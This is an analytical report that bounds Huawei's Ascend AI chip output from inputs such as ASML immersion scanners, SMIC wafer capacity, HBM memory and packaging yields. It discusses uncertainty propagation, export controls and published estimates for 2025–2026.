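# Bounding China's AI chip production from lithography, memory, wafer and packaging inputs

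## What an AI accelerator is made of and why China's output must be inferred

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip for training and running artificial-intelligence models. It joins one or more logic dies, which do the computing, to memory fast enough to supply the data they need. The American company Nvidia dominates the world market, but US export controls have restricted what it may sell to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have built their own accelerators. The largest Chinese producer is Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics group, which sells its accelerators under the name Ascend.

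Neither Huawei nor the Chinese government publishes the number of Ascend accelerators produced. Outside analysts therefore count the supplies that accelerators require (lithography machines, silicon wafers, memory and packaging capacity) and calculate how many finished packages each supply could support. The result for any one input is an upper bound on output, and actual production may be well below it.

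### From blank wafer to finished package

Estimating production from these inputs requires knowing how much of each input one accelerator uses. Huawei's engineers have published details of the Ascend 910C, the company's most capable accelerator in 2025. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a package with two identical compute dies, which share eight memory stacks and exchange data over a fast link. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) confirms that the package has two dies.

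Each logic die begins as part of a blank silicon wafer, a disc 300 mm across. Factories usually measure capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers they begin processing. The factory builds circuits on each wafer layer by layer. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern and fill it with material. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet machines, the most advanced kind, and export controls keep them out of China. Chinese factories instead use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners, which print through a film of water.

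A DUV scanner cannot print the finest features of a 7 nm-class chip in one pass ("7 nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation, not the size of any part of the chip). The factory therefore splits the layers with those features across several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. Each added exposure takes machine time and can introduce errors, but the technique works. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, judges ASML's NXT:1980 DUV scanner fully adequate for 7 nm-class logic, and probably for something finer if the factory can ignore cost.

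Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the 910C's dies are about 665 mm² each, which is large given a practical maximum of roughly 850 mm². CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a think-tank report from March 2025, gives one source's count, which SemiWiki reproduces: about 80 dies fit on a wafer, and roughly 16 of them, or 20 percent, fully worked. An unknown number of others ran with degraded performance, and Huawei had little demand for those. The dies' size is a major reason for the low yield. If defects are spread evenly across the wafer, the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially with its area. Epoch AI calculates that a process with a 70 percent yield on a 137 mm² phone chip would have a yield of only 12 percent on an 800 mm² die.

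The memory comes from a different factory, and usually from a different company. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. To make it, a manufacturer etches vertical holes through the silicon, fills them with copper, grinds the wafers down to tens of microns thick, cuts them into dies and bonds the dies together. Stacking puts a lot of memory within a few millimeters of the logic die. A 910C carries 128 GB in eight stacks of 16 GB each.

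Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks, usually by placing them side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very dense copper wiring. This stage has its own yield, and a failed package can waste good dies and good memory. According to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. Manufacturers probe the dies first to decide which ones to package, then test the finished unit.

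According to the early-2025 figures, one wafer gave 80 dies, of which 16 worked. Those made eight pairs, which used 64 memory stacks and yielded about six finished accelerators. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished accelerator, so some of one year's inputs end up in the next year's output. Because a package needs all its parts, the scarcest one, which analysts call the binding input, limits how many accelerators can be made.

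### What the producers disclose

Huawei designs the Ascend line and has relied on others to make most of the parts. Its main Chinese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) is SMIC, but many of the dies in the Ascend 910C came from TSMC in Taiwan. The research firm TechInsights took apart several samples and found TSMC dies and older memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, as reported in Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). China's candidate to replace those memory suppliers is CXMT, its largest DRAM maker.

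Huawei has come close to disclosing its chip production in public statements but has not given a figure. In September 2026 its rotating chairman David Wang announced that the company had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, systems that link many accelerators into one machine, to more than 370 customers. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) notes that Wang did not say how many chips each supernode contains or break down the shipments. A thousand CloudMatrix384 systems would hold 384,000 accelerators, at 384 each, but Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can hold 8,192, about 21 times as many per system. The count also excludes any accelerators Huawei sold outside supernodes.

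Revenue is not a much better guide to output, because the number of units it implies depends on an uncertain price. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* relays a Financial Times report that Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before. Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the new Ascend 950DT and assumes about $20,000. If every accelerator sold for that much, $12 billion would mean 600,000 units, but at $8,000 each it would mean 1.5 million.

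SMIC publishes far more because it has shareholders to inform. Its *2025 Annual Report* records 9.7 million wafers shipped, revenue of $9.3 billion and $8.4 billion spent on property, plant and equipment. But the wafer total covers everything SMIC makes, including display drivers, image sensors and power chips. SMIC used to split its revenue by manufacturing process, but it dropped that table in its results for the first quarter of 2022, DIGITIMES reported, and in 2020 it had already stopped disclosing its revenue from FinFET, the transistor design behind its most advanced chips.

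CXMT sold shares to the public in 2026. Its prospectus contains revenue and profit forecasts and lists customers such as Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026). It contains almost nothing about high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO* reports three DRAM projects worth 29.5 billion yuan and no dedicated HBM project. The lack of a dedicated project doesn't rule out HBM production, because the company described roughly 28 billion yuan of the money it raised only as working capital. The figure cited for CXMT's HBM yield, around 25 percent, comes from SemiAnalysis's model.

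Huawei also has domestic rivals. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) lists Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head beside Huawei as the companies gaining ground on Nvidia. Baidu's Kunlunxin also competes with Huawei. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts cumulative sales at about 470,000 chips for T-Head, 200,000 for Kunlunxin, 170,000 for Cambricon and 160,000 for Hygon. These are also estimates, though company reports partly support them, and ChinaTalk expects IPO prospectuses to reveal more about revenue and shipments.

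### Why the inputs are easier to see

Foreign suppliers have reasons to disclose their sales that do not apply to Huawei. Most are listed companies that must tell investors where their revenue comes from, and governments that control exports monitor the same sales. Nvidia breaks down its revenue by billing location, which allowed CSIS to establish that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 31, 2023. This figure gives analysts a starting point, but it includes chips with little use in AI, and chips are not always shipped to the customer's billing location. Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue by billing location in one fiscal year but only 2 percent by shipping destination.

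The same holds further up the supply chain. Patel and colleagues count 13 million HBM stacks that China obtained from abroad, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. At eight stacks per package, that is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, publish monthly revenue. Epoch AI treats unexplained jumps in those filings as a sign of smuggled memory, but warns that the method is speculative. Besi and EV Group both make the bonding machines that join dies. Besi reports its Chinese sales every quarter, while EV Group is a private company and reports nothing.

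Counting inputs therefore works best when the parts are foreign, but fewer of them now are foreign. Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei's 2026 production is 1.5 million Ascends. Of these, 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that CXMT could supply and 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM, so about two-thirds of the total may use memory that no foreign company sold.

### Counting computing power instead of chips

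A count of units also hides how much accelerators differ in strength. Analysts usually convert to H100-equivalents, where one equals the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022:

H100-equivalents = units × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

Chips have to be compared in the same number format. Epoch AI normally uses 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second. The 910C does not natively support this 8-bit floating-point format, so Epoch compares it in 16-bit arithmetic, in which the H100 performs 989 trillion. ChinaTalk's totals, which draw on Epoch's data, imply that one 910C is equivalent to about 0.77 of an H100 and the older 910B to about 0.34.

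By this measure, Huawei's newer Ascend 950 is weaker than the 910C, at about half an H100. It has two dies of roughly 400 mm² instead of two of 665 mm², probably because smaller dies yield better at SMIC. Unit counts can therefore overstate the growth in Huawei's computing power. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 Ascends for 2025, most of them 910Cs, which is equivalent to about 550,000 H100s. Epoch estimates 1.5 million units for 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Between the two estimates, units grow by 86 percent and computing power by about 60 percent. Unit counts are even more misleading when comparing companies. Epoch expects Huawei to make a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia in 2026, but less than 4 percent as much computing power.

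The measure ignores memory and software, and it uses the manufacturer's peak figures without adjustment. It rates the 910C at 77 percent of an H100, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, who put it at 60 percent. The measure can also underrate a chip. It counts Nvidia's H20, which was designed to comply with the export rules, as only 15 percent of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for serving finished models to users, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

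### Production is only part of China's supply

Annual production is a flow. The computing power that Chinese companies can use at a given moment is a stock, and much of it never passed through a Chinese factory. ChinaTalk estimated that stock by source, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Median estimate | 90% range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
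| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Chips rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

Legal purchases have the narrowest range, because the sellers file accounts, and smuggling has the widest. Chinese-designed chips make up about a third of the total, so even a perfect production figure would leave most of the stock uncertain. A 910C counts as Chinese even if its dies are Taiwanese and its memory is Korean. The total also includes chips that have burned out.

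Of these quantities, production matters most to the officials in Washington who decide whether to let Nvidia sell to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the quality and quantity of China's own chips a critical factor in that debate. If Huawei could soon meet Chinese demand itself, a ban would cost American companies sales and deny China little. If it cannot, each imported chip adds computing power that China would otherwise lack. The second case appears to hold for now, since Huawei executive Eric Xu acknowledged in September 2026 that the company could not make enough accelerators to meet even domestic demand, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

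Officials also want to know which input is scarce, because a control on that input would limit production. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that it was memory, and pointed out that Beijing had asked Washington to relax its restrictions on HBM but had not asked for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. Forecasters of Chinese AI need to know the total stock of chips, including rented ones. The parties to any agreement that capped each side's chips would need to know this too, and would also have to worry about undeclared accelerators.

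## How an input count becomes a ceiling on chip output

To find how many accelerators one input could support in a year, analysts add the year's new supply to what the company already held, subtract whatever went to other products, allow for losses in manufacturing and divide by the amount one accelerator needs. They repeat this for every input, and output cannot exceed the lowest result:

Output ≤ the smallest, over all inputs, of (opening stock + new supply − other uses) × yield ÷ amount needed per unit

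Opening stock includes any die bank, a stockpile of finished logic dies that the company has not yet packaged. New supply covers legal purchases, smuggling and domestic production. For logic wafers, the main other uses are phone chips and rival companies' accelerators. The yield has to cover every manufacturing stage after the point where the analyst counts the input. Blank wafers therefore need both a die yield and a packaging yield, while finished memory stacks need only the packaging yield.

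For example, Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei began 2026 with about 2.8 million stacks of foreign memory left in its stockpile. If 80 percent of packages survive assembly and each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, the stockpile could supply enough memory for 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000 accelerators.

The number of memory stacks needed depends on the chip. A 910C takes eight and an Ascend 950DT takes four. An Ascend 950PR probably takes none, because it appears to use a slower kind of memory. Chips also differ in which stacks they can use. The 96 GB version of the 950DT needs 24 GB stacks, while Huawei's stockpile consists largely of 16 GB ones. A ceiling calculated for the 910C therefore doesn't apply to Huawei's total chip output. To account for these differences, Epoch AI matches each source of memory to the chips that can use it, calculates how many chips each match allows, and adds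 up the results.

### A worked example for 2026

The researcher Erich Grunewald's model of Huawei's 2026 output compares two inputs, logic wafers and memory. For logic, Grunewald starts from 60,000 wafers a month, Patel and colleagues' figure for SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below. He assumes that 75 percent of these wafers go to Huawei and that Huawei uses half of its share for AI chips. Each wafer holds about 80 complete dies of 666 mm². Grunewald takes the mean of three reported yields, about 43 percent, which gives 35 working dies per wafer.

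| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started in a year | 60,000 × 12 | 720,000 |
| Huawei's wafers | × 75% | 540,000 |
| Huawei's wafers for AI chips | × 50% | 270,000 |
| Working dies | × about 35 per wafer | 9.4 million |
| Pairs of dies | ÷ 2 | 4.7 million |
| Finished packages | × 70% packaging yield | 3.3 million |

Forecasts of the memory supply differ widely, so the model uses a low figure of 2 million stacks and a high one of 7 million. At eight stacks per package and the same 70 percent packaging yield, the low figure supports about 175,000 accelerators and the high one about 610,000.

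Memory is therefore the binding input by a wide margin. The logic supply is enough for more than five times as many accelerators as the high memory figure allows, and almost 19 times as many as the low one. An error in the packaging yield could not reverse this, because the same yield applies to both calculations. Even at the high figure of 7 million stacks, logic would be the binding input only if SMIC delivered fewer than 1.75 million working dies instead of 9.4 million.

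Patel and colleagues also considered memory the scarce input. They had forecast about 300,000 Ascends for 2026 with the memory they expected, and more than 5 million if Huawei could find memory for every die. The two results are not independent, because Grunewald's wafer figure and lower memory figure both come from Patel and colleagues' analysis. Their logic figure is also 50% higher than Grunewald's, so the two analyses agree that memory is scarce but not on how much logic capacity lies idle.

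Prices offer some separate evidence that memory is the binding input, but costly memory would push up the price of an Ascend even if something else limited the number Huawei could make. Reuters sources said that Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), up 20 to 50 percent in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The rival chipmaker Cambricon also raised its prices, and the report links the increases to the soaring cost of HBM. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) describe a worldwide DRAM shortage that they expect to double prices in 2026.

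Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 is more than twice the higher of Grunewald's memory figures. Most of the difference comes from the choice of chips. Half of Epoch's 1.5 million are 950PRs, which use no HBM in its model. The rest are 430,000 910Cs with eight stacks each and 320,000 950DTs with four. Together they contain about 4.7 million stacks, well within Grunewald's range of 2 million to 7 million stacks.

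### Ceilings and estimates

The formula gives a true ceiling only if every parameter takes its most favorable value: the largest stock and supply, the fewest other uses, the highest yield and the smallest amount per unit. If any of them could turn out better than the analyst assumed, output could exceed the calculated ceiling. An estimate uses central values, so actual output may be higher or lower.

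By this standard, Grunewald's 3.3 million is an estimate of roughly how many accelerators SMIC's wafers would support if memory were plentiful. If SMIC used all 60,000 wafers a month for Ascend dies and nothing failed, the same wafers would make about 29 million accelerators. That number isn't useful, because no factory has a perfect yield. In practice, a ceiling uses the most favorable values that seem plausible, so its reliability depends on how well those values are judged.

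Someone calculating a ceiling should also prefer high capacity figures, even though low ones are the cautious choice for an estimate because they guard against exaggeration. Patel and colleagues call their figures for SMIC's capacity conservative, meaning that the true capacity may well be higher, so a ceiling based on them could be too low.

Published estimates often mix ceilings with forecasts. Patel and colleagues wrote that the roughly 2 million stacks they expected from CXMT in 2026 would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. At eight stacks per chip, 2 million stacks make 250,000 chips, so the calculation assumes no packaging losses, as a ceiling would. With a 70 percent packaging yield, the same stacks would make 175,000. But the 2 million is a forecast that CXMT could beat, so the result isn't a true ceiling.

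In a footnote, Epoch AI says that its projections of Huawei's output from Chinese-made memory assume memory remains the binding input through 2028, and that they would still be meaningful as upper bounds if logic or packaging proved scarcer. A shortage of either could indeed only reduce output. However, the projections use median assumptions about CXMT's production, so output could exceed the supposed bound if CXMT does better than the median.

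A ceiling can also turn into an estimate when others repeat it. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce for industry and security, told a congressional hearing that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000", which left out the possibility of a smaller number.

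The scope of the figure also varied. A week earlier Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said that China could make about 200,000 advanced chips, a category that TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) describes as including smartphone chips. The figure cannot include them, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones and SMIC makes their processors. Whether the number is an estimate or a ceiling matters when someone checks it later. Patel and colleagues' estimate of 805,000 Ascends for 2025 would make 200,000 a poor estimate and "at or below 200,000" a false claim.

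### Why inputs do not set a floor

An input count sets a maximum on output but not a minimum. A company with parts for a million accelerators may have built a million or none, because it may be saving the parts, selling them, wasting them or waiting for another input. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Even with TSMC's dies added to the supply, they put Huawei's total output at 805,000, hundreds of thousands fewer than the dies allowed, because there was not enough memory to package the rest.

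Knowing the supply of one input is enough to set a ceiling on chip output, because production stops when that input runs out. To set a floor from inputs, an analyst would need to know that every input was available and that the company used them. Counts of finished products, such as installed systems or audited sales, are better evidence for a floor. Huawei's announcement of more than 1,000 supernodes would have provided a floor if the company had said how many accelerators they contained.

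### How uncertainty in the inputs spreads to the result

Analysts rarely know any of these parameters exactly, so they usually start with a range for each one and calculate a range for the output. The standard tool is Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst sets how likely each input's possible values are, and a computer uses those probabilities to pick a random value for each input, runs the formula and records the result. After many thousands of repetitions, the results form a distribution. The middle result is the median, and cutting off the lowest and highest 5 percent leaves a 90 percent range.

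Scientists use the same method for laboratory measurements. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an international guide to measurement uncertainty, describes it for models with any number of inputs and a single output. The GHG Management Institute, which teaches the method for greenhouse-gas inventories, notes that it can handle probability distributions of any physically possible shape and inputs that rise and fall together. This is useful for chip production because a yield cannot exceed 100 percent and its plausible values may be lopsided.

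Running more random draws in the simulation cannot reveal or correct a bad input range. ChinaTalk used 200,000 draws to estimate how much computing power smugglers brought into China in 2025, and the median was 240,000 H100-equivalents. After news broke of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk raised its lower bound on smuggling, and the median rose 30 percent to 312,000.

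Errors compound because the formula multiplies its parameters. The five uncertain parameters in Grunewald's logic calculation are SMIC's wafer starts, Huawei's share, the share for AI chips, the die yield and the packaging yield. As an illustration, each could be off by a factor of up to 1.2. If all five errors pushed the result in the same direction, it could be off by a factor of up to 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. The true number of packages could then be anywhere from 1.3 million to 8.2 million, compared with the estimate of 3.3 million.

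It is unlikely that five unrelated errors would all point the same way. When errors are independent, some cancel, and their squares add up instead:

(spread of the output)² = sum of (spread of each parameter)², with spreads measured on a logarithmic scale

If five errors are independent and each is a factor of 1.2, the combined error is 1.2 raised to the square root of five, or about 1.5. If 1.2 marks the 90 percent range of each parameter, the 90 percent range of the output is about 2.2 million to 4.9 million. The real range probably lies between this one and the extreme case, because some of the errors are related. A factory that gains experience with a process is likely to waste fewer dies and process more wafers, so an analyst who underrates SMIC may underestimate both its yield and its capacity.

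Yields also multiply within the memory supply. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's HBM3, the generation of memory it is trying to mass-produce, with a 35 percent yield for the DRAM dies and a 70 percent yield for stacking them, or about 25 percent overall. If the true figures were 45 and 80 percent, the overall yield would be 36 percent, and CXMT would get about 47 percent more stacks from the same wafers.

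When one parameter is far less certain than the rest, refining the others barely narrows the estimate. The two memory figures in Grunewald's model differ by a factor of 3.5. Letting the packaging yield vary between 60 and 80 percent widens the range only modestly, from 175,000–610,000 to 150,000–700,000. Better information about how many memory stacks China has would therefore be more useful than better information about packaging.

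Uncertainty about an input that does not bind matters even less. In the illustration above, the lowest logic figure was 1.3 million, well above the highest memory figure of 700,000. A better estimate of SMIC's yield would therefore not have helped an analyst work out how many HBM-equipped 910Cs Huawei could finish in 2026.

When two uncertain ceilings are close together, taking the lower of their central estimates overstates average output. Suppose logic and memory could each support either 80 or 120 accelerators, with equal probability and independently of each other. Each ceiling averages 100, so this method gives 100. But output reaches 120 only if both ceilings are high, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 80, so average output is 90. A Monte Carlo simulation avoids the error by taking the lower ceiling in every draw.

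### Capacity this year, chips next year

The formula compares a year's supply with a year's output, but the two years cover different months. With the five-month lag that Epoch AI uses, chips completed in 2026 come from memory wafers that entered the factory between August 2025 and July 2026.

The timing of wafer starts matters most when capacity is growing quickly. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and would reach almost 30,000 by the end of 2026. If capacity grew steadily over the year, CXMT would start only about 210,000 wafers in 2026, compared with the 360,000 implied by multiplying the December rate by twelve. Only the wafers started from January to July, about 86,000, could become accelerators before the year ended. Wafers started in the last five months of 2025 would add at most 25,000. The usable supply for 2026 is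 then between a quarter and a third of 360,000. In Epoch AI's more detailed model, adjusting for both capacity growth and production time cuts Huawei's 2026 output from domestic memory to a quarter of the unadjusted figure.

Logic figures have the same ambiguity. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. If capacity rose steadily and reached 60,000 only in December, the average for the year would be about 52,500, and Grunewald's 3.3 million packages would fall to 2.9 million. Allowing for the time a wafer spends in the factory would lower that figure further.

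Wafers still in the factory in December belong to the next year's opening stock, and an analyst who ignores them will underestimate that year's chip output. Because lags delay output rather than reduce it, they cause larger errors in annual figures than in cumulative ones.

### How Chinese substitutes widen the range

So far the calculation has treated new supply as a single number. For most inputs it has two parts:

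New supply = imports + domestic output

Analysts can count legal imports fairly well, but they usually have to infer domestic output. Wang and colleagues, for example, found in CXMT's filings that ordinary memory accounted for about 99 percent of its 2025 revenue, and concluded that HBM could have taken up only about 5,000 wafers of its monthly capacity of 265,000. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on the company's sales rather than a count of stacks. Sometimes even the manufacturer is unclear. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, notes that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming a source, while no Chinese manufacturer yet produces HBM in volume.

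As domestic output replaces imports, a larger share of the estimated supply becomes uncertain. Suppose an analyst's central estimate of China's supply is 4 million stacks, enough for 350,000 910Cs at a 70 percent packaging yield. The analyst knows imports exactly but domestic output only to within a factor of two, so true domestic output could be as low as half the central estimate for it or as high as double.

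| Domestic share of supply | Possible supply (stacks) | 910Cs it could support | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8–4.4 million | 333,000–385,000 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 3.0–6.0 million | 263,000–525,000 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.2–7.6 million | 193,000–665,000 | 3.5 |

If *s* is the domestic share, the high end divided by the low end is (1 + *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*/2), which reaches four when China imports nothing. From the first row to the last, the central estimate stays at 350,000 and the analyst knows no less about domestic production. Replacing imports with domestic production is alone enough to raise the ceiling from 385,000 to 665,000.

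The formula also applies to lithography machines and any other input that China once bought abroad. It treats imports as somewhat more certain than they are, because they include smuggled goods, which nobody can count reliably. A shift from legal imports to smuggling would therefore widen the range even if Chinese factories made nothing new.

Huawei's production has already moved far down the table. About two-thirds of the Ascends in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate may use Chinese memory. Even if the number using foreign memory were exact, uncertainty of a factor of two in the number using Chinese memory would mean total output could be anywhere from 1.0 million to 2.5 million. The foreign-memory number is also uncertain, because some of it depends on smuggled memory, a flow that Epoch calls highly speculative.

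## Lithography: from ASML scanners to wafer capacity

Immersion scanners are the easiest of these inputs to count because one company, ASML, sells nearly all of them. Its share of the immersion market is 98.7 percent, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (AI Futures Project, June 2026). A memory stack goes into one accelerator, but a scanner prints wafers for years. The ceiling on production in any year therefore depends on all the scanners China has accumulated, and stopping new deliveries does not lower it.

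### How many scanners China has bought

ASML breaks down its sales by machine type and by region, but not by both together. The *Financial performance* chapter of its annual report lists 279 DUV systems sold in 2025, down from 374 in 2024, but not the number of immersion scanners that went to China. Customs records do not provide this number either, because tariff codes do not separate immersion scanners from simpler dry scanners, which print through air.

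In 2024, China's share of ASML's revenue understated its share of the machines ASML sold. China accounted for 36 percent of total revenue, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026), and 41 percent of revenue from machines alone, according to ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. But it bought 59 percent of the machines and 70 percent of the immersion scanners, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained sales data from ASML and four other toolmakers. The shares differ because China cannot buy EUV machines, which cost far more. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* wrongly presents the 41 percent as a share of units, which would understate the number of machines China bought by almost a third.

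The committee put China's share of ASML's immersion units at 26 percent in 2022 and 45 percent in 2023, before it rose to 70 percent in 2024. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024, so about 90 went to China. AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 "DUV machines" from 2021 to 2024. That number must cover only immersion scanners, since China bought roughly 250 lithography machines of all kinds in 2024 alone.

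Nobody has published a count of the immersion scanners China bought in 2025, but ASML's revenue shares allow a rough estimate. *ASML's Systems Sales Grow in Double Digits* (Roy, 2026) reports that immersion scanners brought in 42 percent of ASML's machine revenue and China 33 percent. ASML sold 131 immersion scanners that year. If China had spent all its money on them at the average price, it would have bought 33 ÷ 42 × 131, or about 103. China also bought dry scanners, which lowers the estimate, but its immersion models were probably cheaper than average, which raises it.

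In July, ASML (2026) forecast that it would ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026 and that China would provide about 20 percent of total sales, down from 33 percent in 2025. Because total sales have grown, China's spending would fall by only 18 percent, to €8.8 billion (20 percent of €44 billion). ASML has also underestimated China's share before. In July 2025 it forecast about 25 percent for that year.

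| Period | Immersion scanners sold to China | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | about 90 | 180 for 2021–2024, minus 2024 |
| 2024 | about 90 | 70% of 129 |
| 2025 | up to about 103 | revenue shares |
| 2026 | up to about 84 | 2025 figure, reduced by 18% |

The total is up to about 370 machines, plus those China bought before 2021. TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) reports that ASML's China president put the company's machines in the country at about 1,400 in November 2023, but that figure includes scanners of every type and measuring equipment. Some of the machines may also be in foreign-owned factories, such as SK Hynix's DRAM plant in Wuxi.

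### What the export rules still allow

The ban on EUV machines dates from 2019, when Washington pressed the Netherlands to block a sale to China. In late 2023 the Dutch government also restricted exports of ASML's best immersion models (the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i) to anywhere in China.

Most Chinese factories can still buy the older NXT:1980i, which US rules kept only from a small set of advanced ones, such as SMIC's 7 nm lines. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the 2050i and 2100i dropped to zero. So most of the roughly 90 scanners China bought in 2024 were probably 1980is.

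ASML needs a Dutch licence for every immersion scanner that leaves the European Union, and the EU added the same requirement to its control list in November 2025, as ASML notes in its annual report. The Dutch government should therefore know the model and declared buyer of each machine, but it does not publish this information, which would settle most of the uncertainty in the table above. Since January 2025 the Netherlands has also required licences for certain metrology and inspection systems, which measure wafers and check them for defects. A US rule extending the Entity List, the US export blacklist, to companies at least half owned by listed ones would have affected a few of ASML's business partners. Washington suspended the rule until November 10, 2026 as part of a trade agreement with China.

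Gaps between the allies' rules have helped Chinese buyers. Japan and the Netherlands often match new US controls six months late or not at all, according to Patel and colleagues, and Chinese companies use the interval to order years' worth of equipment. The effect is visible in 2024 sales to Chinese companies that were already under US restrictions. The three big American toolmakers sold them $786 million of equipment, while Tokyo Electron of Japan sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion.

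The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would close much of this gap. It would extend the restrictions on immersion scanners to all of China and make servicing controlled tools in advanced Chinese factories an export violation. In mid-October 2026 the bill was still pending, and ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued that it would speed up China's work on competing machines, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

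### From scanners to wafers

The number of wafers that a group of scanners can process follows from four quantities:

Wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × productive hours per month ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

ASML rates the NXT:2100i at 295 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. China cannot buy that model, and factories rarely reach the rated speed, so 250 wafers an hour is a reasonable round figure for a scanner on a Chinese line. If the scanner does useful work for 70 percent of a 720-hour month, or 504 hours, it makes 126,000 exposures a month.

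The number of exposures per wafer is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much multi-patterning a factory uses, and SMIC does not publish the total. If we assume 35 immersion exposures per wafer, one scanner supports 3,600 wafers a month. The 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected of SMIC in 2026 would then need 17 scanners.

All the inputs except the 295 are assumptions, so it is worth checking how far they could move the answer:

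| | Favorable | Central | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 295 | 250 | 150 |
| Productive time | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Wafers per month per scanner | 7,200 | 3,600 | 900 |
| Scanners needed for 60,000 wafers | 9 | 17 | 67 |

The two extremes differ by a factor of eight, but even the poor case uses just over a third of the 180 scanners China imported from 2021 to 2024.

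If all 180 scanners printed only 7 nm-class wafers at the central rate, they would process 648,000 wafers a month. Grunewald's yields give about 12 finished Ascend 910Cs per wafer, so the ceiling would be about 95 million accelerators a year, more than 60 times Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Making 1.5 million 910Cs a year takes about 10,000 wafers a month, which three scanners could process. A real production line needs more than three because machines break down and factories often dedicate a scanner to particular layers to keep the alignment consistent, but neither reason comes close to explaining the gap between three scanners and 180.

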